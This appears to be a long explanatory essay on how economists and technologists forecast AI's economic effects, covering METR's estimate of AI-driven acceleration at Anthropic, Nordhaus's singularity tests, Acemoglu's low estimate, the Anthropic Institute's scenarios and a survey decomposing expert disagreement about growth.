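Around 2024, the companies also started putting much more of that computing power into reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and letting models use more of it on each question. Epoch AI notes that these changes came within a few months of each other, so no one can tell from the data how much each contributed. Such changes can produce a burst of progress that later fades. If reinforcement learning's share of a training budget rises from 1% to 50%, it grows 50-fold, but after that it can at most double.

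The 2024 break almost certainly wasn't an intelligence explosion, since Anthropic estimates that AI was still leading less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026. AI tools were helping people write code before then, but not nearly enough to explain a doubling of the pace in 2024.

AI is a more plausible cause of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. METR compared the company's progress since October 2025 with its earlier trend, using Anthropic's own version of the ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and estimated that AI might account for about 80% of it. On those figures, progress without AI's contribution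 would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR had no decisive evidence for the 80%, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The 1.9 could also be too high if Anthropic trained its models too closely to the benchmarks, or if the company had been progressing slowly before.

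Even if METR is right, a doubling of speed also fits Ord's middle phase, when machines are replacing people. To find out whether the returns to research are high enough for an explosion, researchers would have to compare the growth in capability with the growth in all the inputs, including AI labour. If progress keeps speeding up while the supply of chips and money doesn't, self-improvement becomes the leading explanation.

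### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus worked out how an approaching singularity would affect ordinary economic statistics. He first circulated his tests in 2015 and published them in 2021, before the present AI boom. They start from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. Suppose capital and labour each earn half of all income, and capital then grows 100-fold while labour stays the same. Capital's share of income rises to 91% if σ is 2, but falls to 1% if σ is 0.5. An economy heading for a singularity through cheap computers should therefore show a rising capital share long before growth becomes explosive.

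| What Nordhaus measured | What an approaching singularity would do | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Keep rising | No acceleration |
| Wage growth | Keep rising, as each worker gets more capital | No acceleration |
| Capital relative to output | Rise ever faster | No acceleration |
| Capital's share of income | Rise towards 100% | A slow rise |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rise towards 100% | A rise |
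| Spending on information goods | Take a growing share of budgets as prices fall | Little sign of it |

Only two of these series were clearly moving toward a singularity, and Nordhaus calculated that at their current speed it was about a century or more away.

Productivity growth has picked up a little since then. In American business outside farming, output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and by about 2% a year from 2019 to 2025. That is still slower than during the dot-com boom, when productivity grew by nearly 3% a year for almost a decade before slowing again. Single quarters mean very little, since productivity fell at an annual rate of about 2% in the first quarter of 2025 and rose at nearly 5% in the third.

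Capital's share has also continued to rise. In the same part of the economy, workers received about 63% of the value of output in 2000 and a little under 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share going to capital and other non-labour income therefore rose from about 37% to 46%. At that pace, it would take more than 90 years to reach 80%, so the newer data barely change Nordhaus's estimate of a century.

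Much of that rise came before 2012, so AI can't be the main cause. Economists also blame weaker unions, competition from imports and the growing power of large companies. The share that goes to computing equipment has fallen since the dot-com boom, whereas a singularity driven by cheap computers would require it to rise.

Investment has changed more than any other series. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion in capital spending for the year, most of it for AI, compared with roughly $400 billion in 2025. The planned total is about 2% of American GDP, and the increase alone is about 0.8%. However, some of the money goes to imported chips and to data centres abroad, which don't add to American output.

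Spending on AI can raise growth for a while before AI makes any customer more productive. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of the economy, accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates would probably have encouraged other investment. Building a data centre adds to GDP just as building a hotel does, but spending has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. Whether the data centre leads to faster growth afterwards depends on how people use it.

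The tests could miss an approaching explosion. Wages might accelerate at first and then fall once machines can replace workers completely, so slow wage growth doesn't rule one out. The tests are also designed to detect a gradual approach. If AI capable of most jobs arrived within a few years, the capital share would provide little warning, because it would start to rise quickly only when firms began to replace people.

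### Why GDP would show a break late

Most of the delay comes from diffusion, because a firm that buys AI has to reorganise its work, retrain people and find out which results it can trust. Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, said in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The productivity boom usually credited to computers didn't start until the mid-1990s.

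Measured productivity can even fall at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Employees who spend a year redesigning a firm around AI are making a valuable investment, but the statistics include their hours and leave out much of what they create. Later, the firm produces more with the same staff, and productivity appears to jump.

GDP also leaves out much of what people get free or nearly free. Someone who used to pay an accountant $300 and now gets the same advice from a free chatbot is $300 better off, but the accountant's fee disappears from GDP. If the person spends the $300 on something else, GDP returns to its earlier level but still doesn't include the free advice. A scientific result, such as a proof that settles a famous problem in mathematics, may also add almost nothing to GDP.

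The first figures are also often wrong. In September 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced a preliminary correction that lowered its count of American jobs in March of that year by about 900,000, or 0.6%. If output and hours per worker stay the same, 0.6% fewer workers means each produced 0.6% more. That is more than the difference between productivity growth of 1.5% and 2%.

Even in final data, normal ups and downs can hide a break. Suppose productivity growth typically differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points in a year, and we need average growth over the new period to be about two standard errors above the old trend to be fairly confident of a break. If AI raises the trend by one point, that takes nine years. If AI raises it by five points, one year is enough. We could therefore detect explosive growth in GDP fairly soon after it began, but would need much longer to tell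 whether AI is as important as electricity.

### What would tell us soonest

The earliest useful evidence will come from inside AI research.

| When | What would favour continuing acceleration | What would favour a single jump or a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Within months | New ECI records keep landing above the line of 14 points a year | New records fall back to the line |
| In about a year | On an unchanged set of tasks, each doubling of the time horizon comes sooner than the last | Doublings stay near 3.6 months or get longer |
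| When growth in computing power slows | Progress continues to speed up | Progress slows too |
| In one to two years | Models design tests and choose research problems that experts find useful | Models get better at coding but stay weak at judgement |
| In one to three years | Horizons in companies' everyday work catch up with the benchmarks | The gap that Naam describes keeps growing |
| Over several years | Productivity grows by more than 4% a year across many industries | Gains stay within software and a few other fields |

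The second test could be decisive quickly. The two example paths differ nearly sixfold a year after they cross, well beyond the usual error in a time horizon. The comparison in the third row is better for identifying the cause, but companies would have to publish how much computing power their research uses.

Time horizons may become too long to measure just when the answer matters most. If they keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, by November 2027. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing a single task of that length would take almost 1,100 hours of work, more than 40% of the time people spent on all the tasks in the original study.

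## Why do economists take forecasts of AI capability from technologists?

Every estimate of AI's effect on growth depends on some figure for what AI will be able to do. Academic economists publish few measures or forecasts of AI capability. The main measures come from METR and Epoch AI, and the best-known forecasts come from AI companies and groups such as the AI Futures Project.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) treats any forecast of AI's economic effects as a combination of a capability forecast and a diffusion forecast. It says that computer scientists who build benchmarks and researchers who collect predictions work mainly on capability, while economists work mainly on diffusion.

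Technologists generally do the forecasting, but economists still have to put some number for AI capability into their models. Some assume that the technologists are right, and some assume that AI stays at roughly its present level. Others calculate several scenarios or model AI progress themselves.

### Assuming that the technology exists

In September 2025, Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek held a conference at Stanford for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large network of American academic economists. Brynjolfsson opened it by asking everyone to "suspend disbelief". The organisers had told the authors to "start with the assumption that a technology like that exists" and work out what it would mean for their own area of economics.

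Sixteen economics papers started from a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of an AI company, of a "country of geniuses in a data center". Agrawal and colleagues explain this as millions of AI systems that match or beat the world's brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

The organisers described the forecast as a scenario with a "non-zero probability" and acknowledged significant uncertainty about whether and when such AI would arrive. Korinek makes a similar argument in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. He cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Amodei on how soon transformative AI might come, notes that critics consider recent advances overhyped, and concludes that the possible consequences are too large for economists to ignore.

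Starting from an assumption works well for some questions. Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb modelled AI as "genius on demand" and found that firms would underuse it at first, because managers have organised most work so that it doesn't need a genius. That conclusion holds whether the geniuses arrive in 2027 or 2060. Economists could also make the assumption without predicting explosive growth. Benjamin Jones wrote his paper on laboratory bottlenecks for the same conference.

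But people can easily drop the condition when they repeat a conditional result. In 2026, the three organisers helped launch a public statement that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", Forbes (2026) reports. It added that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. "May" could mean a probability of 5% or 95%, and a government would prepare very differently for each.

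### Keeping AI at roughly its present level

The MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The paper relies on Hulten's theorem, a rule for small changes. Under this rule, if a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by those tasks' share of all costs multiplied by the proportional saving. For example, if tasks that make up 10% of all costs become 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 1%.

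Acemoglu needed three numbers. For the share of tasks exposed to AI, he used 20%, from ratings that researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere had published in 2023. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, with suitable software around it, could at least halve the time the task takes. For the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years, he used 23%, from a study of computer vision. Experiments with AI tools suggested an average saving of 27% on labour costs. Labour is only a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the saving on total cost is about 15.4%. The gain over ten years is then:

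Tasks affected = 20% × 23% = 4.6%

Productivity gain = 4.6% × 15.4% = 0.71%

That is about 0.07% a year, and a later version of the paper lowers the ten-year total to 0.66%. Acemoglu considers even this too high because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, while many other tasks depend on context. Adjusting for this, he lowers the total to 0.53%.

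*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts, from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year to 30 points. Several official forecasts reuse parts of Acemoglu's calculation. Economists at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank applied his framework to Europe, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the same 23%. Because the low forecasts overlap in this way, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

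If AI became able to help with two thirds of all tasks and nothing else changed, the ten-year gain would still be only 2.4%. But better AI would also raise the other two numbers in the formula, the share of exposed tasks where firms find AI worth using and the savings on each task. Tripling all three numbers multiplies the result by 27, to about 19% over the decade, or nearly 1.8% a year. Beyond that the formula becomes unreliable, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. The formula also leaves out any effect of AI on research.

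The exposure ratings date from the time of GPT-4, and the time horizon of the best public models has since grown about 400-fold. In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected AI to affect about 5% of tasks and raise productivity by about 0.55% over a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). He said that huge gains would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which is AI that can do roughly whatever people can. He doubted that it was near, partly because current models could not judge the mood of a room or make unobvious connections between fields. The results of that autumn make the second objection hard to maintain for mathematics.

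Acemoglu rejects the technologists' forecast and makes his own, that capability will stay near its present level. This is quite a bold prediction after three years of rapid progress, though it may look cautious. Even if he is wrong about capability, his total could still turn out to be about right if firms adopt AI slowly enough.

### Leaving the number open

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, lets readers choose the inputs to a model that produces forecasts up to 2030. The main inputs are the share of tasks AI can do, how widely people use it on those tasks, and how much it helps on each one. Others are how often AI replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how easily displaced workers find new jobs. The researchers worked out three scenarios, which they say are not predictions, and assigned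 them no probabilities.

In the table, Acemoglu's figures cover ten years, while the scenarios compare the start of 2030 with an economy without AI.

| | Acemoglu | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 37% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
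| Gain in GDP | 1% to 1.5% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in 2030 | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario is very close to Acemoglu's calculation, except that the gains arrive by 2030. The three values for the share of tasks within AI's reach come from the low end, the middle and near the high end of the OpenAI-led ratings that Acemoglu also used. So a leading sceptic and a paper from an AI company's institute both rely on technologists' judgement of which tasks AI can do.

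The scenarios also help show how much depends on capability. The model multiplies the first three rows together, and their product, measured in logarithms as in the model, is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. A wider range of tasks contributes a factor of 2.5, wider use a factor of 3, and bigger gains per task a factor of about 2.7. If AI could do half of all tasks by 2030 but people used it on only a fifth of those, it would affect 10% of tasks instead of 30%. Purely economic assumptions matter a lot too. The GDP gain in the extreme scenario ranges from 21% to 43%, depending on how readily investors supply capital.

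Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one with Tonetti in which growth reaches only 2.3% in 2040 if past trends continue. The two results are compatible because they are based on different assumptions about what machines will be able to do and how soon.

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults to see what their expectations of AI would imply for GDP. The typical respondent expected AI to handle six of eight tasks as well as a professional by 2030, though 40% said it would never make a Nobel-level discovery. Among respondents who answered every question, the median forecast implied a GDP gain of 8.6%, and the middle half ranged from 3% to 19%. Expressing forecasts as GDP gains makes people's disagreements easier to compare, but it doesn't show who is right about AI.

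### Economists who model AI progress themselves

Other economists try to work out how capability will change, including Aghion and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu, and Basil Halperin and Korinek. Halperin and Korinek worked with Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, on the model in which software research sets off explosive growth.

Technologists also borrow from economists. Models of a software intelligence explosion mostly start from Jones's equation for how research produces ideas, and Epoch AI's GATE model uses the same type of growth theory. An economist who adopts a forecast from such a model is therefore relying partly on assumptions about diminishing returns that came from economics.

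People also move between the two groups. In *Economists, mobilize*, METR researcher Joel Becker points out that many of the most influential researchers on the economics of AI are former academic economists or might otherwise have become one. He names Tom Cunningham, who used to work at OpenAI and is now at METR, and Tamay Besiroglu. "Economists" and "technologists" are convenient labels for two ways of thinking about AI, but some people fit both.

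It is hard to find an economist who says outright that the profession should leave AI capability to technologists. Karger and colleagues come close, but they describe a division of labour without arguing that economists should keep to it. *Taking AGI Literally*, by Cunningham, quotes a broader doubt from the economist John Horton, who said, "I'm not sure economists are all that insightful about very big picture stuff." Horton added that many of the best post-war economists had judged the Soviet Union's future less accurately than ordinary members of the John Birch Society, an American anti-communist group. That is a reason to distrust economists on big questions, but it doesn't show that technologists are any better. Most of the evidence that economists defer comes from their assumptions, and some economists, such as Acemoglu, don't defer at all.

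### Why they leave it to others

One reason is habit. In the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, technology improves at a constant rate that the model does not explain. An economist chooses the rate and uses the model to work out how saving and population then determine output. Using a technologist's forecast instead of that constant doesn't change the method. But habit can't be the whole explanation, because economists have long had models that try to explain technological progress. Paul Romer published one in 1990 in which technology comes from research that firms pay for, and Jones's equation followed five years later.

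Economists also know less about the technology. Few of them could judge whether a new training method will still work at a hundred times the scale. AI companies see their systems before anyone else does. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from a model it had not released, so an economist studying the best public models would have been looking at older technology. It makes sense for economists to defer on next year's capabilities to people who have already seen some of them.

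Many economic questions do not depend on who is right about timing. If wages might one day be a small part of national income, a government that relies on income tax needs to know what it could tax instead. Economists can work that out without predicting the year, and the work would take too long to leave until the change was under way.

Technologists' recent record also gives economists a reason to trust their forecasts of AI. After a lecture in Berkeley, Charles Jones reportedly said that technologists had been right about how AI would develop over the previous few years. He can accept much of their view of AI and still disagree with them about the economy.

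Another reason is concern for reputation. Cunningham expects both his economist friends and his friends in AI to ask why he is wasting time on these ideas, the economists because they think the ideas are obviously wrong and the AI friends because they think they are obviously right. joelbkr tells economists that it is worth the risk of colleagues thinking them cranks, and says he knows tenured professors at top-ten departments who privately agree with him. Beginning a paper with "suppose that AI can do this" lets an economist study the subject without seeming to believe the forecast. This probably explains some of the appeal of conditional analysis, though nobody has measured how much.

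### What gets lost

Economists who study climate change use physicists' estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. This works because the planet's response does not depend on interest rates or wages. But AI progress is affected by economic conditions, because companies respond to prices and expected profits when they decide how many chips to buy, whom to hire and how much to spend on experiments.

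A capability forecast usually contains an economic forecast. Someone who expects computing power to keep growing at its recent pace is assuming that investors will keep paying for it. Economists are well placed to question that assumption, but if they take the capability forecast as given, they accept the assumption too.

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios show the difficulty of forecasting AI capability separately from the economy. The share of tasks within AI's reach follows a preset curve up to 2030, whatever happens to growth, incomes or anything else in the model. In the modest scenario, AI makes American GDP 1.6% larger in 2030. Four companies alone planned capital spending of about 2% of GDP in 2026, most of it for AI. Some of their revenue comes from abroad, and the benefits would continue after 2030, but investors who saw such small gains might well spend less, and AI would then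 improve more slowly. In the extreme scenario, the owners of capital receive 81% more income than they would without AI, so they would have both the money and the motive to build more of it.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out important feedback between research and automation, and therefore can't produce a singularity. Even in the extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, because physical tasks still limit research. They say their estimate of the effects on innovation is probably a lower bound. This simplification is sensible for a forecast of the next few years, but it means the scenarios can't help answer whether progress will accelerate.

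Whether progress will accelerate depends heavily on diminishing returns to research and on how well one input replaces another, which are standard subjects in economics. But economists can't settle the question alone. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers on whether thinking can replace computing power, depending on which kind of experiment they counted. Economists know how to estimate an elasticity from prices and spending, but engineers are more likely to know which experiments matter, so either group working alone is likely to get an important part of the problem wrong.

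An economic assumption can also contain a forecast of AI capability. Cunningham defines AGI as AI that can do every task a person can do, including physical tasks through a robot. Human labour can't be a bottleneck once such AI exists, because there is nothing left that only people can do. Economists who expect human bottlenecks to keep growth modest for decades are therefore also predicting that AGI is decades away, and Cunningham would like to understand why they are so confident. Jones and Tonetti, for example, are forecasting capability when they base the speed of automation in their main scenario on American data since 1950, although this looks like an ordinary estimate from economic history.

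### Is it a question about history?

Fisher and Severini, two political theorists at Georgetown University, doubt that technologists have as much authority here as people assume. They accept deferring to experts on technical questions, such as whether present methods will keep improving with scale. But they argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about how technology and history work in general, and that knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to settle it.

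They reduce the dispute to three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent and whether we could tell if it was, how far ahead we can reasonably predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stagnate. They believe none of these questions has a scientific answer.

Their best example is a long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a singularity in the mid-2040s, and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the history of technology, while Modis sees S-curves that will level off. Kurzweil used much of Modis's own data, so better data alone would not have ended the argument. Modis's method had its own problems. He fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s and expected use to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

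Fisher and Severini are also wary of surveys of AI experts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used such surveys to argue that human-level AI was likely by the middle of this century. But in the more recent one, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. People who attend conferences on advanced AI are more likely to expect it soon. An economist who treats the average answer as a neutral technical estimate may be adopting one side's view of history.

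They are right that technical knowledge can't justify extending a curve indefinitely, but evidence can do more to answer their questions than they claim. Whether a machine is truly intelligent hardly matters for economic growth. A proof that passes a computer check is correct whether or not we call the system that wrote it intelligent. On innovation, which of their three possible futures occurs depends on whether new ideas arrive faster than the obstacles to finding more. Economists can partly measure this by estimating the returns to research, r, even if the result holds only for the period they studied.

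As with Thorstad's examples, the falling research productivity in Fisher and Severini's argument doesn't rule out accelerating progress if the number of researchers grows fast enough. They cite evidence that research productivity halves about every 13 years and say that believers in accelerating progress should expect it to double. More contact with growth theory might have prevented this mistake.

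They want more philosophers of history and science and more political theorists in the debate, but they don't single out economists. They blame universities for dismissing long-term questions about technology, and argue that people in the industry therefore developed these ideas without academic criticism. Economists deserve some of that blame, since they have studied technological change more closely than most academics.

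### Why technologists might still know better

The most serious objection to giving economists a larger role is that their evidence comes from research done by people. Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to more than 40 years of data, while the most important news about AI comes from the last three to five. AI might change the numbers that growth models hold fixed. If it makes earlier discoveries easier to find and combine, the difficulty of finding new ideas might rise more slowly, which would lower β. If it directs research better, it could also reduce duplicated work and raise λ. Estimates of β and λ from human research could then be wrong, however precise they are.

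This is a strong reason not to give economists the last word, but technologists have the same problem. Their trend lines also come from a period when people did most of the research, and they can't know any better than economists whether those trends will continue under full automation. Technologists do have earlier access to new systems and more practical experience of building them, which makes them better at noticing when an old assumption has stopped being true, but not at knowing what should replace it.

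joelbkr holds the technologists' view about as firmly as anyone. He sees no sign of AI progress slowing on any trend and takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence could follow within a few years. Yet he doesn't want economists to take his word for it. He expects many of them to say that they have little to contribute on when AI will sharply speed up its own research, or on how soon superintelligence would follow, and he thinks they are very wrong.

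He would like economists to run randomised trials of AI on real technical work, survey the same technical workers repeatedly to see how their productivity changes, and build growth models of AI research. They could also work out which of the data held by AI companies would be most informative. He gives much lower priority to studies of how last year's AI affected some group of workers. He thinks newcomers could contribute quickly because there is so little existing research. By his own account, much of METR's work falls embarrassingly short of what the subject needs.

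## Do the two groups disagree about AI or about the economy?

Tom Cunningham wrote in 2025, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI's capabilities will improve, and much less over its present effect on the economy, how quickly firms will adopt it, or how well it can replace human services. If economists and technologists disagreed only about what AI will be able to do, economists could end the dispute by accepting the technologists' forecast.

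The 14 growth forecasts that Cunningham collected seem to support him. The low ones are mostly based on AI staying near its present level. Goldman Sachs, for example, got about 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year by assuming that AI handles tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale, with no robots. The two highest, 18 and 30 points, come from models in which machines eventually do nearly all work. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also starts with which jobs AI can automate when it explains why Acemoglu's and Korinek's numbers are so far apart.

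Published numbers are weak evidence about why people disagree. Korinek and Suh calculated what would follow if machines could do everything within 20 years, without predicting that they would. Ege Erdil, lead author of Epoch AI's GATE model, has said that he doesn't personally expect growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Acemoglu could accept both calculations and keep his own forecast.

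One large disagreement on the list has little to do with future capability. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times his figure. They were considering much the same generation of AI as Acemoglu, but interpreted the research behind each input differently.

### Asking the same people both questions

Karger and colleagues ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest in policy research. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

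Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does nearly all jobs of up to five days | Matches or beats every human freelancer |
| Research | Writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | Helps laboratories make rapid improvements | Cuts years of research to months or days |
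| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people | Do it in any American home as fast as most people | Do household chores and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |

The scenarios counted an ability only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. They didn't specify how widely AI would be adopted, so a respondent could believe that AI would be able to do a job in 2030 but that hardly any firm would use it.

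Each respondent gave a probability for each of the three scenarios and forecast American economic growth under each one. They also gave an unconditional forecast, which allows for all three. Because the same people gave both the probabilities and the forecasts, the researchers could separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about its effects on the economy.

Recent time horizons and AI's results in mathematics have already overtaken part of the slow scenario. The descriptions of robots have aged much better.

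### Similar views of AI, different views of growth

The groups hardly differed about AI. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14%, AI experts 16%, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%. Economists and AI experts both put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at a little over 60%.

Their median forecasts of annual growth were:

| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
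|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The largest gap between economists and AI experts is in the last column, where both groups imagine the same AI in 2030. Any disagreement between these two samples is therefore about what happens to the economy afterwards. Even so, 5.3% is much closer to 3.5% than to the 30% that would count as explosive growth.

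The economists' forecasts aren't especially low by the standards of their profession. Government and private forecasters mostly expect growth of about 2% for 2025–2029, and less in the long run. The economists' forecasts under rapid AI progress imply an American economy 25% larger in 2050 than their unconditional forecasts do.

In their written explanations, economists most often said that powerful technologies take a long time to spread, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. According to Karger and colleagues, several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Even if AI could outperform people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expected it to spread slowly, assisting with only 24% of working hours that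 year and 62% by 2050.

These are mainly beliefs about the economy, but some economists also feared that rapid progress could lead to social unrest or a loss of control over AI. The survey can't show whether a lower growth forecast reflects a different view of AI's dangers or a different view of economics.

### How the variance splits

To measure the disagreement, Karger and colleagues combined the forecasts into one distribution and divided its variance into four parts. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters:

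| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Each growth figure is the middle of a range, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise. Suppose someone repeatedly picks one of the two forecasters at random, picks a scenario using that forecaster's probabilities, and draws a growth rate from that forecaster's range for the scenario. The results vary because each forecaster is unsure which scenario will happen and how fast the economy would grow in it, and because the two forecasters disagree about both.

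| Source of variance | A and B | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenario is | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A and B disagree mainly about AI, while the real economists disagree mainly about its effects. Disagreement about the effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029, and disagreement about AI itself accounts for 0.3%. Karger and colleagues therefore reject Cunningham's claim. But most of the variance, about 84%, comes from individual economists being unsure what will happen.

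Two other comparisons support the result. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had a median growth forecast of 2.6% for 2025–2029, against 2.2% for the rest, and the two groups' answers overlapped heavily. Karger and colleagues also compared their survey with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, another FRI project, which included many of the same questions in February 2026. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a probability of 20%, twice the main survey's median, but the panel economists' median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was still 2.5%. The two surveys involved different economists, so the second comparison is only suggestive, but it is what we'd expect if views about AI had little influence on growth forecasts.

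### Why disagreement about capability counts for so little

The last row of the table equals the variance in the probabilities that forecasters give to rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the growth gap between the scenarios.

A and B give probabilities of 40% and 10%, each 15 percentage points from their average of 25%. In the combined distribution, average growth is 7.6% if progress is rapid and 2.24% otherwise, a gap of 5.36 points. (A's forecast counts for more under rapid progress, because A thinks it more likely.) The contribution is:

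0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65

The total variance is 6.05, so disagreement about capability accounts for 11%.

For the economists, the published results imply a gap of only about 1 point for 2025–2029, and probabilities with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points:

0.08² × 1² = 0.006

Their total variance is about 2.2, which gives the 0.3% in the table. The figure is tiny mainly because respondents expect rapid progress to add so little growth. If it adds only one percentage point, even strong disagreement about whether it will happen can't change the growth forecast much.

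If everything else stayed the same, disagreement about capability would matter more than disagreement about effects once the gap exceeded about 7 points. It would matter about 15 times as much if every economist expected 30% growth under rapid progress.

The same arithmetic applies when one person changes their mind. If the median economist raised the probability of rapid progress from 10% to 50%, their expected growth would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. For someone who expects 30% growth under rapid progress, the same change would add about 11 points. That person therefore has more reason than the economist to follow every new result from METR.

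This helps explain how Cunningham could reach his conclusion. People who all expect full automation to cause explosive growth will argue mainly about when it will arrive. But if one person expects 30% growth from a given level of AI and another expects 3.5%, they disagree about the economy, however likely each thinks that level is. If one economist in ten had expected 30% growth under rapid progress and the others had kept their answers, disagreement about economic effects would have been about a hundred times as large as disagreement about AI capability.

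Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% in the combined distributions so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. The cap is sensible for describing typical opinion, but it removes much of the difference between moderate and explosive growth, the difference that matters most here.

### Problems with the scenarios

Each scenario combines several abilities, so two people who imagine rapid progress may have different AI systems in mind, such as brilliant software with clumsy robots or brilliant versions of both. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement about AI could then look like disagreement about economics. They think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. But if many respondents doubted the robots, their low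 growth forecasts partly reflect a belief about what AI can do. They would be treating physical work as a weak link, although the scenario says that robots can do it.

The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, because the survey collected full ranges only for the rapid-progress and unconditional forecasts. Economists disagreed widely about how likely slow progress is, with the middle half giving it probabilities from 17% to 60%. The calculation counts the effect of that disagreement as disagreement about economics. But the economists' median forecasts under slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points, so correcting this would probably reclassify only one or two per cent of the variance.

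The dates matter more, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while the first growth forecast is an average over the five years to the beginning of 2030. If AI became dramatically better in 2029 or 2030, little of the effect would appear in that average. Even a sharp acceleration in the final year is compatible with a low average. For example, four years of 2.5% growth followed by 6.6% in 2029 would average 3.3%, which is the economists' median forecast under rapid progress.

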